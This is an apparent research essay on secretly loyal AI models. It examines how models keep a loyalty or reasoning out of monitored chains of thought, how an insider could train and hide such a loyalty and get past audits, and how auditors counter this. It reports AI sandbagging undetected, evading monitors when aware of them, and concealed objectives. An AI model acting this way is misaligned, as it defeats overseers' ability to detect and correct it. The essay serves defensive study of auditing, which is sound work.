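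Another suspicion is that models learn to write more guardedly from pretraining text, which now contains many discussions of companies reading their models' reasoning. One critic also observed that Astra's losses were concentrated in tests where a model had something to hide, such as those involving destructive actions. A general gain in silent reasoning would affect harmless tasks as well. But the relevant thought may also be shorter in the tests with something to hide, in which case capability would explain the pattern too.

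The last candidate explanation is unintended training. OpenAI had already found that its graders accidentally saw some of the reasoning of earlier models, and Anthropic had found much more of this exposure in its own. In the discussion beneath *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a member of the research team guessed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had unusually high controllability because Anthropic had put pressure on its reasoning, and that newer Claude models scored lower because that pressure had stopped. If the guess is right, high controllability could result from past training on the reasoning. Nobody has shown that this happened with Astra.

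The two abilities probably don't share a single cause. Capability explains much of the growth in silent reasoning well, since silent reasoning tracks perplexity across many models. It explains controllability less well, because controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, a stage that hadn't raised it before. This suggests that something about the training changed. Korbak found that the two abilities correlate strongly across a few generations of OpenAI models, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause because almost everything about successive models improves together. Outsiders can't settle the matter, partly because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

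The capability explanation is the worst one for anyone hoping to find a secret loyalty by reading a model's reasoning, because it would mean that the evidence shrinks with every generation at every company. If the cause is instead a training choice, developers could reverse it. OpenAI says in the system card that it is looking into whether it can undo the rise in controllability in future models. It also says it won't accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a limit, which it doesn't name, unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned.

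### Reasoning that Astra couldn't hide

OpenAI asked Astra to solve mathematics problems while working on another task, without alerting a monitor. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor that could read its reasoning and see its actions, and was instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics, detected the extra work every time. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can conceal one line of reasoning inside ordinary text about something else, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that take little reasoning.

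This is good evidence for the argument from serial steps. When a problem was too hard for Astra to solve silently, its working appeared in the trace and a monitor recognised it. The test favoured the monitor, though, because stray algebra stands out in a trace about something else, and the monitor knew to look for algebra. An auditor who doesn't know the principal doesn't know what subject to look for, and a sentence about a contractor wouldn't stand out in a trace about city contracts.

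OpenAI's inference also needs a qualification, because the notes a task requires may not be incriminating, as with the revolutionary's train schedule. The mathematics test gives reason to expect visible evidence of misbehaviour only when the incriminating part is itself too hard for the model to do without writing it down. As models become able to do more reasoning silently, less misbehaviour will meet that condition.

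Astra did much better on tasks that need little reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to sandbag, it could do so without detection, and the company thinks it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried this covertly. A model secretly loyal to a politician could serve him in much the same way, by doing slightly worse work for his opponents. For example, it could stop checking a rival's speech for errors, which takes little reasoning.

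### Omitting on instruction and omitting by habit

In almost all these measurements, researchers had told the models to leave something out. Ifeng Tech reports that UK AISI limits its finding on omission to such tests and gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. OpenAI gives a similar caveat about Astra and adds that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

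Training a model to keep a secret affects its reasoning differently from instructing it to keep one. An instruction c adds text to the request x, so the reasoning z comes from p(z | x, c) while the weights stay the same. Training changes the weights, and therefore p(z | x) itself. A controllability test measures how much an instruction can change a finished model's reasoning, so its result doesn't set an upper limit on how much training could change it.

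Instructing a model to leave something out of its reasoning and training it to do so also fail in different ways. A model told to avoid "chromosome" has that word in its prompt and tends to use it, and it may well write about trying not to. If training has made a thought improbable, the model has no such tendency to resist and no instruction to mention. Google's accidental penalty, for example, made a model mention hacking less often, though nobody had instructed it to leave hacking out. In March, when controllability scores were at their lowest, OpenAI also said that low controllability doesn't guarantee high monitorability, because direct training pressure on the reasoning could still degrade it. An auditor who finds that a model can't follow a simple rule about its reasoning therefore learns very little about whether someone trained it to keep a secret.

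The usual test of silent capacity has the same gap, because it measures how well a model can solve problems without writing when nobody has trained it to solve them silently. Baherwani and colleagues cite earlier work in which training enabled a model to answer more than half of a set of school mathematics problems with no visible reasoning. Someone who knows in advance which judgements a loyalty will require could in principle raise a model's silent capacity for those judgements alone, and a general benchmark might not show the change.

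Most controllability tests also measure a shallower kind of control than keeping a secret would need. In the same discussion of the March study, a commenter worried less about banned words than about a model steering its reasoning to excuse a particular action. A model could fail every lowercase test and still argue fluently for the brother's firm, because it was trained on millions of arguments for a conclusion and far fewer examples of reasoning in lowercase. OpenAI says its test covers a narrow set of ways to control reasoning and might over- or underestimate the ability.

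A model's control over its reasoning matters mainly if the model is broadly loyal, because it might then decide to keep its principal out of its reasoning. A model with a narrow loyalty has no reason to decide what to write, so its control hardly matters. In 2025, a broadly loyal model would usually have failed to leave its principal out, however strong its motive. Astra's scores suggest that a comparable model might now succeed, at least when its reasoning is short.

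The system card gives a small sign that a model can attempt this without being instructed to. In some cases, Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew a monitor was present, which Sol didn't do. These tests had still set Astra a forbidden task, and nobody had given it a loyalty. But if knowing about a monitor can be enough, someone who trains a broad loyalty into a model may not need to separately train it to leave that loyalty out of its reasoning.

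## Could an insider train an allegiance out of the visible reasoning?

An insider who wants a model to serve a politician in secret needs more than a model that never mentions him. Five things have to be true of the same model:

1. The loyalty guides what the model does.
2. The model's written reasoning leaves the loyalty out.
3. Both the loyalty and the silence about it last, in situations the insider didn't foresee and through any later training.
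4. Auditors who test the model don't find the loyalty.
5. Nobody finds evidence of it in the training records.

The insider's chance of success is

P = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅

where each p is the chance of meeting one condition given that the model already meets the ones before it. If each were 70%, the insider would succeed about 17% of the time. Nobody knows the real values. Researchers have shown some of these things separately, mostly for narrow loyalties, but no published experiment appears to have tested all five on one model.

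### Making the loyalty work

Lamerton and Roger trained a narrow loyalty to a politician out of their models' visible reasoning. The models, which have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each acted on the loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations that met the activating condition. The loyalty appeared less often in conversations made up by Petri, an automated auditing agent. Petri knew both the politician and the condition, but the loyalty appeared in only 40%, 50% and 40% of its 20 conversations with each model. Lamerton and Roger think training had made the behaviour especially narrow, and that an attacker with better resources could close the gap.

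The loyalty also has to be to the right person. One variant of the 7B model encouraged extreme acts on behalf of the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations, mostly for politicians whose politics were similar to the intended one's. The true figure may be nearer 13, because the judge model tended to over-count. The variant seems to have learned loyalty to a type of politician, which would make the loyalty easier to notice.

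Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, imagines someone who tries to train a model to nudge users towards North Korea's view of nuclear policy, but ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere. He doubts that this problem will stop attackers, because the loyalties researchers have trained so far mostly behaved as intended. That is a fair reading of the evidence on narrow loyalties, but a broad loyalty can go wrong in many more ways.

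A follow-up experiment took a small step towards breadth. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* describes further training of the 1.5B model. The researchers sorted its help for the politician into five kinds and measured how evenly it used them by the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of each kind. A model that always helped in the same way would score 0. The score rose from 0.54 to 0.81, and the model began to attack opponents' credibility, which it hadn't done before. But the loyalty still depended on a user with extreme intentions, so only the range of actions had widened. The experiment used one small model and one principal, and relied on another model to judge almost everything.

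*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls it an open question whether current methods can produce a loyalty in which the model decides for itself when to act or what to do. Kwon expects this to take much more training data than a simple backdoor, because the model has to pursue its principal's interests in situations that no training example covered. One critic replies that a capable model already knows who the principal is, what he wants and how a secretly loyal person would behave, so little is left to teach. Kwon agrees that the model has this knowledge but doubts that a little training would turn it into a lasting disposition to act.

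The critic's argument is more convincing for small favours than for long plans. Pretraining text is full of advertisers, propagandists and advisers with an undeclared interest, so a model is trained on many examples of slanted advice. It is trained on far fewer examples of someone steering a government towards a politician's goals for years without anyone noticing.

Even a capable model might not know what a broad loyalty requires. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* asks whether a loyal model should obey its principal's instructions or pursue his values, and what it should do when his wishes conflict or change. An insider who installs a narrow loyalty can decide these questions in advance.

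### Keeping the loyalty out of the reasoning

Lamerton and Roger's models don't reason before they answer, so they leave this condition untested. *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (Severi, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) and *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provide more direct evidence, showing that small models can follow a planted rule while their reasoning looks clean. An auditor therefore can't assume that a narrow loyalty would appear in a model's reasoning.

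A fixed rule is much simpler than a broad loyalty. Suppose a model is trained to favour a paving firm owned by a politician's brother. If the two men fall out, the model will still favour the firm. A broadly loyal model would have to learn of the quarrel, work out what the politician now wants and decide whether helping him is worth the risk. If that took more steps than the model could do without writing anything down, it would have to do some of the work in its written reasoning. Nobody has shown that a model can do all this without any visible sign of the loyalty in that reasoning.

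Small models in an experiment also differ greatly from a frontier system under audit. A company trains its leading models in several stages, and different teams may check the data, the graders and the finished model. But a loyalty might be easier to keep out of a larger model's visible reasoning, because larger models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and some recent ones have much better control over what they write.

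### Lasting through new situations and later training

Later training can remove a model's loyalty to an insider, or only its habit of keeping that loyalty out of its written reasoning. If it removes the loyalty, the insider's plan fails, but people may never learn that he tried. If the model stays loyal but stops hiding it, its written reasoning starts to expose him.

The sleeper agents kept inserting vulnerabilities after standard safety training, which is good evidence that narrowly loyal behaviour can last. It is less clear how long a model would keep such a loyalty out of its written reasoning. Safety training may not affect a rule that stays inactive throughout, but training a model to explain itself more fully might lead it to mention the rule. An insider can't count on knowing what training his colleagues will do next.

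Banerjee gives the example of a loyalty that an insider adds nine months into a year of training. It would have to survive the remaining three months, and then the updates that companies keep making after release. He thinks the insider would also have to make the model resist changes to its loyalty. That resistance would give auditors something else to look for, because a model that resists correction is a concern whatever goal it is protecting.

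To hide a broad loyalty, a model must keep it out of its written reasoning in every kind of situation where it might think about its principal. In Skaf and colleagues' experiment, the model also learned to hide unpenalised strings, but those strings belonged to a recognisable class. Thoughts that might reveal loyalty to a politician can concern subjects as different as paving contracts and coalition talks, and it is unclear whether a model trained to omit some of these thoughts would also omit the rest.

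Heavy use of the model makes this harder for the insider. If the politician's interests come up in a million conversations a month and the model leaves him out of its reasoning in 99.9% of them, it still mentions him in a thousand. The insider needs the model to almost never mention the politician, or the company to read little of the reasoning.

A loyalty that lasts for years also has to pass from one model to the next. Banerjee worries most about models that can train their own successors, because a loyal one could pass its loyalty on without further help from the insider. Kwon sees an opportunity for defenders, because a model can do small favours almost anywhere but has to interfere with the development of other models to pass on its loyalty, and that leaves much less activity to watch.

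### Getting past audits

Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never exposed the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger had trained into their models through questioning. The researchers tried five techniques at each of three levels of knowledge that left out the name, and collected 30 responses from each model for each combination. None of the 1,350 responses from the three main models revealed the loyalty. When auditors knew the name, their success rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model.

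Zero successes in 30 attempts is weak evidence that a technique doesn't work, because one that worked 5% of the time would still fail all 30 about a fifth of the time. Together, the 1,350 failures are stronger evidence, though the responses to each technique came from only ten different prompts at each level of knowledge.

Knowing everything in advance didn't always help auditors either. In Petri's conversations, the unaltered 1.5B model gave loyal-looking responses 70% of the time, more often than the loyal version did. A weak model may encourage an extremist no matter which politician benefits, so an auditor has to check whether changing the politician changes the responses. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the 7B model by substituting four other politicians. Under questioning, the model showed the behaviour 18% of the time with the politician it was loyal to, and 4% to 8% with the others.

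In the follow-up experiment, which widened the range of actions, auditors without the name still found nothing. Detection rose from 10% to 19% among auditors who had it. This is weak evidence that a wider loyalty gives auditors who know the name more to find.

Detection rates also depend heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked, and the success of audits varied greatly with the training method. An audit that works well on one set of test models may therefore miss a behaviour that an insider trained in by a different method.

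The insider's task is harder if the model does something drastic. Advice on political violence looks dangerous whoever benefits from it, so an ordinary safety check can catch it without detecting the loyalty behind it. The same is true of tampering with another model's training. A broadly loyal model could avoid such acts and do only small favours, but it would then provide less of the help that might make the loyalty worth installing.

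### Evidence in the training records

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) concerns attackers who tamper with training data to install a secret loyalty and then use the model to seize power. Lamerton and Roger found that such data can be much easier to detect than the finished model. They mixed their training examples with ordinary conversations, drew 100 samples at random from each mix and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning the samples were.

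| Share of the mix that was poisoned | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

In the most diluted mix, the two false alarms were ordinary conversations with explicit content. Lamerton and Roger argue that one poisoned example should be enough to start a full investigation, because there is no innocent reason for post-training data to show a model giving practical advice on political violence.

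A real training set is far larger, and *AI Integrity* warns that when a set contains trillions of tokens, even an extraordinarily accurate filter can let through enough poisoned text to compromise a model. But while a filter has to remove nearly all of that text, an investigator needs to recognise only one example. Suppose a set of ten million examples contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and a filter flags 90% of them along with 0.1% of the honest ones. It flags about 900 poisoned examples and 10,000 honest ones. Someone who reads 50 of the flagged examples at random has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example.

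The investigator still has to recognise the insider's training data. *AI Integrity* cites an experiment in which a model acting as judge couldn't filter out the poisoned examples even though it knew exactly how the attack worked. Kwon points out that this attack made models favour a particular country, which is very different from a loyalty that leads a model to plan and weigh risks. Nobody knows whether such inconspicuous data could install a broad loyalty. If it can't, the insider would need examples that are easier to spot, and probably more of them than a narrow loyalty would require.

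Training a model to keep a loyalty out of its visible reasoning could also leave evidence, such as a changed reward or a grader with access it shouldn't have. OpenAI scanned its past training runs for accidents of this kind, and such a scan could also find deliberate cases. *AI Integrity* recommends logs that nobody can alter and snapshots of the model throughout training. Complete snapshots would take an enormous amount of storage, though. Auditors also may not be able to rule out tampering by repeating the training, because the same procedure doesn't produce exactly the same model twice.

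### Kwon's dilemma

Kwon suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that training examples might instill a broad loyalty more easily if they included reasoning about the principal. Examples that contain only answers teach a model what to do in particular situations, so they might have to cover a very wide range of situations to produce a broad loyalty. Examples with reasoning might teach the model how to think about its principal's interests, and it might then apply this to situations that no example covered.

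But such examples would openly discuss how to serve a particular person, so anyone who read the data could see what they were for. The trained model would then tend to write similar reasoning, which a monitor could flag. The insider therefore seems to face a trade-off, because the reasoning that may help a loyalty generalise also exposes it.

Some evidence supports the dilemma. Kaplan's models, trained on answers alone, learned to give harmful medical advice but mostly stopped when they reasoned. A loyalty trained without reasoning might also fail when the model reasons, including in the long tasks where a principal could gain most. But this evidence is weak, because Kaplan's models were small and giving bad medical advice is different from being loyal.

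The dilemma could fail in at least three ways. One is that a broad loyalty may not need examples of reasoning, as Kwon's critic would expect. The model could already know how to serve the politician and need only a push towards doing so. OpenAI's o3-mini did generalise broadly from rewards on its answers alone, picking up a "bad boy" persona, but the persona still showed in its reasoning.

Reasoning could also spread a loyalty without looking like loyalty, for example if the model has come to believe the politician is unusually honest. The disadvantage for the insider is that such a model is openly biased. *AI Integrity* describes systematic political bias as the easiest kind of subversion to detect, because auditors can ask the model about politics many times.

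Finally, the revealing reasoning might disappear later while the loyalty remains. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect on reward hacking, though training may do nothing to maintain a loyalty. If the model needs its reasoning to work out what helps the politician, losing that reasoning could also make it less effective at helping him or her. It might keep habits it has already formed, such as favouring certain firms, but lose the ability to handle new situations, which would leave the broad loyalty closer to a narrow one.

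No experiment has shown a loyalty that stays broad after the visible reasoning stops revealing it, so the dilemma seems to hold for now on long and unfamiliar tasks. It barely applies to small favours, which a model can do well without much reasoning. It would also weaken if models came to do most of their reasoning outside the text, since a loyalty could then rely on reasoning that nobody can read.

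The dilemma also assumes that the monitors work. Kwon notes that even blatant reasoning would pass if someone had compromised the models that check the data and the traces. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, an attacker with access to the training pipeline could compromise a monitor. An insider who did this would then have to hide two tampered systems instead of one.

### Deliberate and accidental hidden goals

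A hidden goal can also arise from training by accident. In that case, nobody is studying the audits to help the goal escape detection, or trying again when a version fails. An insider can do both, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that he may be able to prepare the attack using computing power outside the company.

Insiders also have better access than outside attackers. According to *AI Integrity*, post-training data comes mostly from private sources that outsiders can't reach, and companies may vet it less carefully than text from the public internet. An insider may also know how the company's data filters work. The company can divide this knowledge among teams, but then fewer people understand the whole system. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they can't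 yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior staff can't, but they may work directly on the data and the weights while attracting less attention. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions a Chinese news report, cited by Reuters, that an intern had sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Details are scarce, and damaging a model is much easier than giving it a particular loyalty.

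The insider's main disadvantage is that only loyalty to the right principal is useful to him, while any hidden goal is a danger to the developer. If it is generally hard to give a model the goals one intends, insiders will struggle too. An insider might even hand power to a model he believes is loyal, then find that it has some other goal.

Clean reasoning makes this mistake more likely. If the model never mentions the politician in its reasoning, the insider can't read it to check whether the model serves the politician, his party or nobody in particular, and has to judge from its behaviour instead. Banerjee points out that an attacker will usually want a way to confirm the loyalty is there, and that defenders might find the same method. If a password triggers the loyalty, the insider can run a check that defenders can't, but a broad loyalty without a password has to affect the model's behaviour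 in ordinary situations, which defenders can also create.

An insider must also tamper with the training, for example by altering the data or changing the reward. Developers control the points where this can happen, so they can require a second person's approval and keep a log. These controls don't guard against a goal that arises from training no one has tampered with. In one earlier audit exercise, the auditors identified a model's hidden goal after they found the training data that had implanted it.

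Banerjee thinks an insider would probably have an AI research system do most of the work, because it would be too difficult for one person. If so, the insider would have to describe the aim to that system in fairly plain language, and the company could search its chat logs for those instructions. An executive who can switch off the logging would escape this check.

### Retries, penalties and excuses

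Being able to retry gives an insider a large advantage. Suppose an audit catches 90% of his attempts. If he can make 20 independent attempts in private, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. That version may have passed by luck, in which case a fresh audit would probably catch it. But if it passed because the audit has a blind spot, repeating the same kind of test won't help.

Each attempt also carries a risk. Let p be the chance that an attempt passes the audit, and d the chance that someone notices the attempt itself, for example in the access logs. If the insider keeps trying until he either succeeds or someone notices, his chance of success is

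P = p(1 − d) / (p + d − pd)

With p at 10% and d at 5%, the insider succeeds about 66% of the time. If better records raise d to 30%, his success rate falls to about 19%, even though the audit is no better.

Penalties can deter an insider but have no effect on a goal that arises by accident. If success is worth B to the insider and getting caught costs him C, the attempt is worth making when

P · B > (1 − P) · C

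At a 66% chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile if the gain from succeeding (B) is at least about half the loss from failing (C). At 19%, B has to be more than four times C. Those lower odds might deter an engineer with a grievance, who has a career to lose and little to gain, but they might not deter an executive who hopes to control a government.

The legal threat isn't entirely certain either. *AI Integrity* says that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the paper says no court is known to have tested it against employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

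An insider who gets caught may also claim that the loyalty arose by accident. This would be more believable if the model were loyal to someone like Elon Musk, whose views Grok 4 consulted without xAI intending it, than if it were loyal to an obscure employee. A loyalty that seems designed to avoid detection is harder to explain as an accident, so training signs of it out of the reasoning could make the insider look guiltier. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both mistakenly let graders see their models' reasoning, and an insider could blame the missing evidence on a similar error.

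## How to check a model whose reasoning says nothing

An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning can easily conclude too much. Clean reasoning is evidence of innocence only if a guilty model would probably have written something incriminating. The likelihood ratio expresses how strong that evidence is:

LR = P(clean reasoning | loyal model) / P(clean reasoning | honest model)

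The odds of loyalty after the audit are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Clean reasoning is strong evidence against loyalty if the ratio is near 0, and almost no evidence if it is near 1.

Two hypothetical auditors each test a model that has a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) of being secretly loyal to a politician. The first sets long tasks about coalition talks, on which 90% of secretly loyal models would write something incriminating at some point. The second asks for short recommendations about paving firms, on which only 4% would. In both audits, 2% of honest models would write something that looks incriminating.

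| | Coalition talks | Paving firms |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal models that look clean | 10% | 96% |
| Honest models that look clean | 98% | 98% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Chance of loyalty after a clean result | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Chance of loyalty after an incriminating result | 83% | 18% |

The paving audit hardly changes the auditor's view when it finds nothing. Even an incriminating result is weak evidence, because honest models produce false alarms half as often as loyal models produce real leaks. Reading more traces helps if a loyal model leaks at random, as in the earlier calculation of rare leaks, but not if something always prevents the leak.

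Nobody knows how often a secret loyalty trained in by an insider would show in a model's written reasoning. An auditor can estimate the rate from test models with planted traits, but the estimate may be too high, because an insider has more reason than a researcher to keep trying until the reasoning no longer reveals the secret. The auditor therefore also needs evidence from outside the reasoning.

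### Do the stated reasons produce the answer?

If the loyal model writes that it chose the brother's firm because the firm's crew can start in May, the auditor can change the start date in the file to August and ask again. An honest model should now be less likely to recommend the firm, while a loyal one may still recommend it and cite its price instead. One such switch is weak evidence of loyalty, because a firm can be the best choice for several reasons. Loyalty becomes a more likely explanation if the model keeps recommending the firm as the auditor removes its advantages, but stops recommending rival firms as soon as they lose theirs.

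The auditor can also remove the firms' names and ask a model from another company to choose. *AI Integrity* suggests that governments buy AI systems from several developers and let employees use each system to check the others' work. An insider at one company is unlikely to have tampered with the other companies' models. But the models may share biases from similar training text, or disagree for innocent reasons.

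A more systematic test measures whether any of the written reasoning affects the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used a method developed by Du and colleagues. They cut off a reasoning trace at successive points, let the model continue from each one many times, and checked whether any added stretch of reasoning changed the probability of the trace's final answer by more than ten percentage points. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, judged everyday ethical disputes, only 15% of its traces contained such a stretch. When the larger GPT-OSS-120B answered hard science questions, 42% did.

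A trace can fail this test even if the model is hiding nothing. The model may have settled on its answer when it read the question, or many small steps may each have contributed a little. Still, the low figure for ethical disputes suggests that when a task also depends on judgement, such as choosing a paving firm, an auditor may be reading reasoning that had little to do with the decision.

### Changing only the name

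A secret loyalty has to benefit someone, so an auditor can replace the beneficiary's name with another, leave everything else the same, and see whether the model's answer changes. This name-swap test doesn't depend on anything the model writes about its reasons.

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether politicians accused of breaking spending rules acted reasonably. The model gives a favourable verdict in 62% of 400 cases when the politician belongs to one party, and in 50% of 400 cases when the politician belongs to another. If the name made no difference, both rates would be estimates of the same number, about 56%. The standard error of the gap, which is its typical size from chance alone, would be

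√( 0.56 × 0.44 × (1/400 + 1/400) ) ≈ 0.035

The observed gap of 0.12 is about 3.4 times as large. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 1,600 comparisons.

This calculation treats the two sets of cases as separate. A better design uses the same 400 cases twice and counts the verdicts that flip when the name changes. If 60 flip in favour of the first party and 12 in favour of the second, the gap is still 12 points, but it is now

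(60 − 12) / √(60 + 12) ≈ 5.7

standard errors from zero, because the cases in which the name made no difference no longer add noise.

Either result is good evidence that the party's name affects the verdicts, but neither establishes that anyone intended this or that the model is loyal to the party. Pretraining text that is more favourable to one party could produce the same gap, and so could a bias against the other party. The model may also have learned real facts about the two parties that make one more believable. The auditor can't avoid this problem by inventing parties, because a model loyal to a real party wouldn't be expected to favour an invented one.

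Someone with access to earlier versions of the model can narrow down the cause. If the gap was already 12 points before the final stages of training, nobody installed it in those stages. If it was zero, the investigators know to examine the data and rewards used in those stages.

The statistics can also mislead. An auditor who tests 1,600 possible beneficiaries should expect about one gap this large by chance. If the 400 cases are mostly rewordings of a few questions, the true variance may be three times as high, as Kaplan found in his own tests, and the gap is then only about 2 standard errors instead of 3.4. If a model favours its principal by only two percentage points, the auditor needs about 14,000 separate cases for each name to reach 3.4 standard errors. A broadly loyal model might also notice thousands of nearly identical questions and behave well until they stop.

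Knowing the right name isn't enough to detect a narrow loyalty. One test on Lamerton and Roger's 7B model distinguished the politician it was loyal to from four others, but the prompts included both the name and the activating condition. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri to hold 20 conversations about each of the five politicians. When Petri was given the activating condition, the right politician stood out on three of its four scores. When it was given only the name, swapping the politicians made no meaningful difference.

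Lamerton and Roger note that an auditor could in principle test every plausible principal with every plausible condition. With 50 principals, 40 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditor would have 40,000 conversations to judge. They consider searching even a moderately broad set of candidates too expensive, and recommend starting with the most likely ones. A broad loyalty is easier to test for in this respect, because it might affect any question in which the principal has a stake.

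### Searching without a suspect

The name-swap test needs a list of names. *AuditBench*, the collection of test models by Sheshadri and colleagues, measures how well an auditor can find hidden behaviours without one. It has 14 such behaviours, each installed in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that doesn't reason before it answers. One is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others include flattery, opposition to AI regulation, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all 56 models not to confess their hidden behaviours.

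The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each test model at length and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an investigation as successful if any of the ten was right. They repeated the investigation 16 times for each test model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
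| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| A helper model that writes many raw texts for the test model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the test model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the first words of the test model's replies | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the helper model. Without it, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat, partly because the auditor seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the investigations where the auditor could have had the model continue raw text, it never did.

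The favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers is the behaviour most like a narrow loyalty, because it depends on who is asking. The auditor rarely found it in plain chat. When the helper got the test models to write users' messages, the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the models treated people from different companies. With the helper, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version and 14 of 16 of another. Lamerton and Roger tried a similar technique on their own models and found nothing unless they included the politician's name, so the technique may not work for other loyalties.

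How the researchers trained a model affected the auditor's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of investigations of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. For that group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat, and nine of the twelve lowered it.

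We can use these rates to estimate how much a failed search should lower suspicion. If an auditor never accused an honest model, a failed search with the best tool would have a likelihood ratio of 0.42 and would lower a 10% suspicion to 4.5%. At the average rate for the hardest group, the ratio would be 0.78 and the suspicion would fall only to 8%. An insider has a strong incentive to produce a model like those in the hardest group.

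The true values are probably less favourable, because the benchmark can't measure false accusations when all 56 models had a hidden behaviour. An auditor that makes ten guesses about every model will also make ten about a model with nothing hidden. Even with good evidence, the auditor sometimes named the wrong behaviour. For example, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor called it sycophancy.

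### Looking inside the model or at its training data

A model computes its answer from activations, so a loyalty that affects the answer must also affect the activations, even if the model writes nothing about it. The loyalty is hard to recognise among billions of numbers, and *AuditBench* included several tools to help find it. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable subjects. An activation oracle is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Steering changes the activations, for instance in a direction associated with honesty, so that the auditor can see how the answers change.

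These tools worked very well in some cases. For one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in one of 16 investigations with plain chat. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the helper-model techniques, which don't read activations, each reached 15.

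On average the tools helped less. In the easiest group they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the auditor did three to four points worse with the tools than with plain chat. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models often claimed faults they didn't have and the auditor wasted effort on those.

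Lamerton and Roger are more hopeful, citing work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple probes detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. But they did not test any such method on their own models, and it is unknown whether the probes would work on models trained to resist them. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to see in activations than ones that arise more diffusely, because this kind of training changes a small and readable part of what the model represents. An insider's narrow loyalty might be easier to detect for the same reason, though a broad loyalty would probably be spread more widely.

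An earlier exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), gave human auditors more to work with. The researchers trained a model to pursue high rewards by exploiting flaws in how it was graded, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could reveal the objective. Access to the training data also mattered, because auditors could identify the objective from the texts that had implanted it, without the model disclosing it.

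Three out of four is a better record than the auditor's in *AuditBench*, but it comes from one model with one hidden goal. In another exercise, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. An outside auditor can usually only talk to the model too, while the company, and possibly the insider, has the training data and the weights.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

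A developer could also try to fix uninformative reasoning without penalising anything the model writes. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, without specifying what the reasoning should contain or showing it to a monitor.

They measure this by mutual information, which is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a request X, reasoning Z and output O, it is

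I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

where H is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. If a model picks each of two paving firms half the time, someone who has seen only the request faces one bit of uncertainty about its choice. If the reasoning lets that person predict the choice with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning carries about 0.53 bits of information.

To turn this into a reward, the developer has the model answer the same request several times and asks how probable each output would have been after each of the other attempts' reasoning. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after that of three other attempts, the average is 0.35, and the reward before adjusting for length is

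log(0.8 / 0.35) ≈ 0.83

An output scores 0 if it is equally likely after any of the reasoning traces. The method focuses on the least informative traces, so the model can't raise its score just by improving traces that were already clear. It also limits how much the model can change the output that follows a given piece of reasoning. Otherwise, the model could give ordinary sentences a private meaning, making them informative to itself but not to a monitor.

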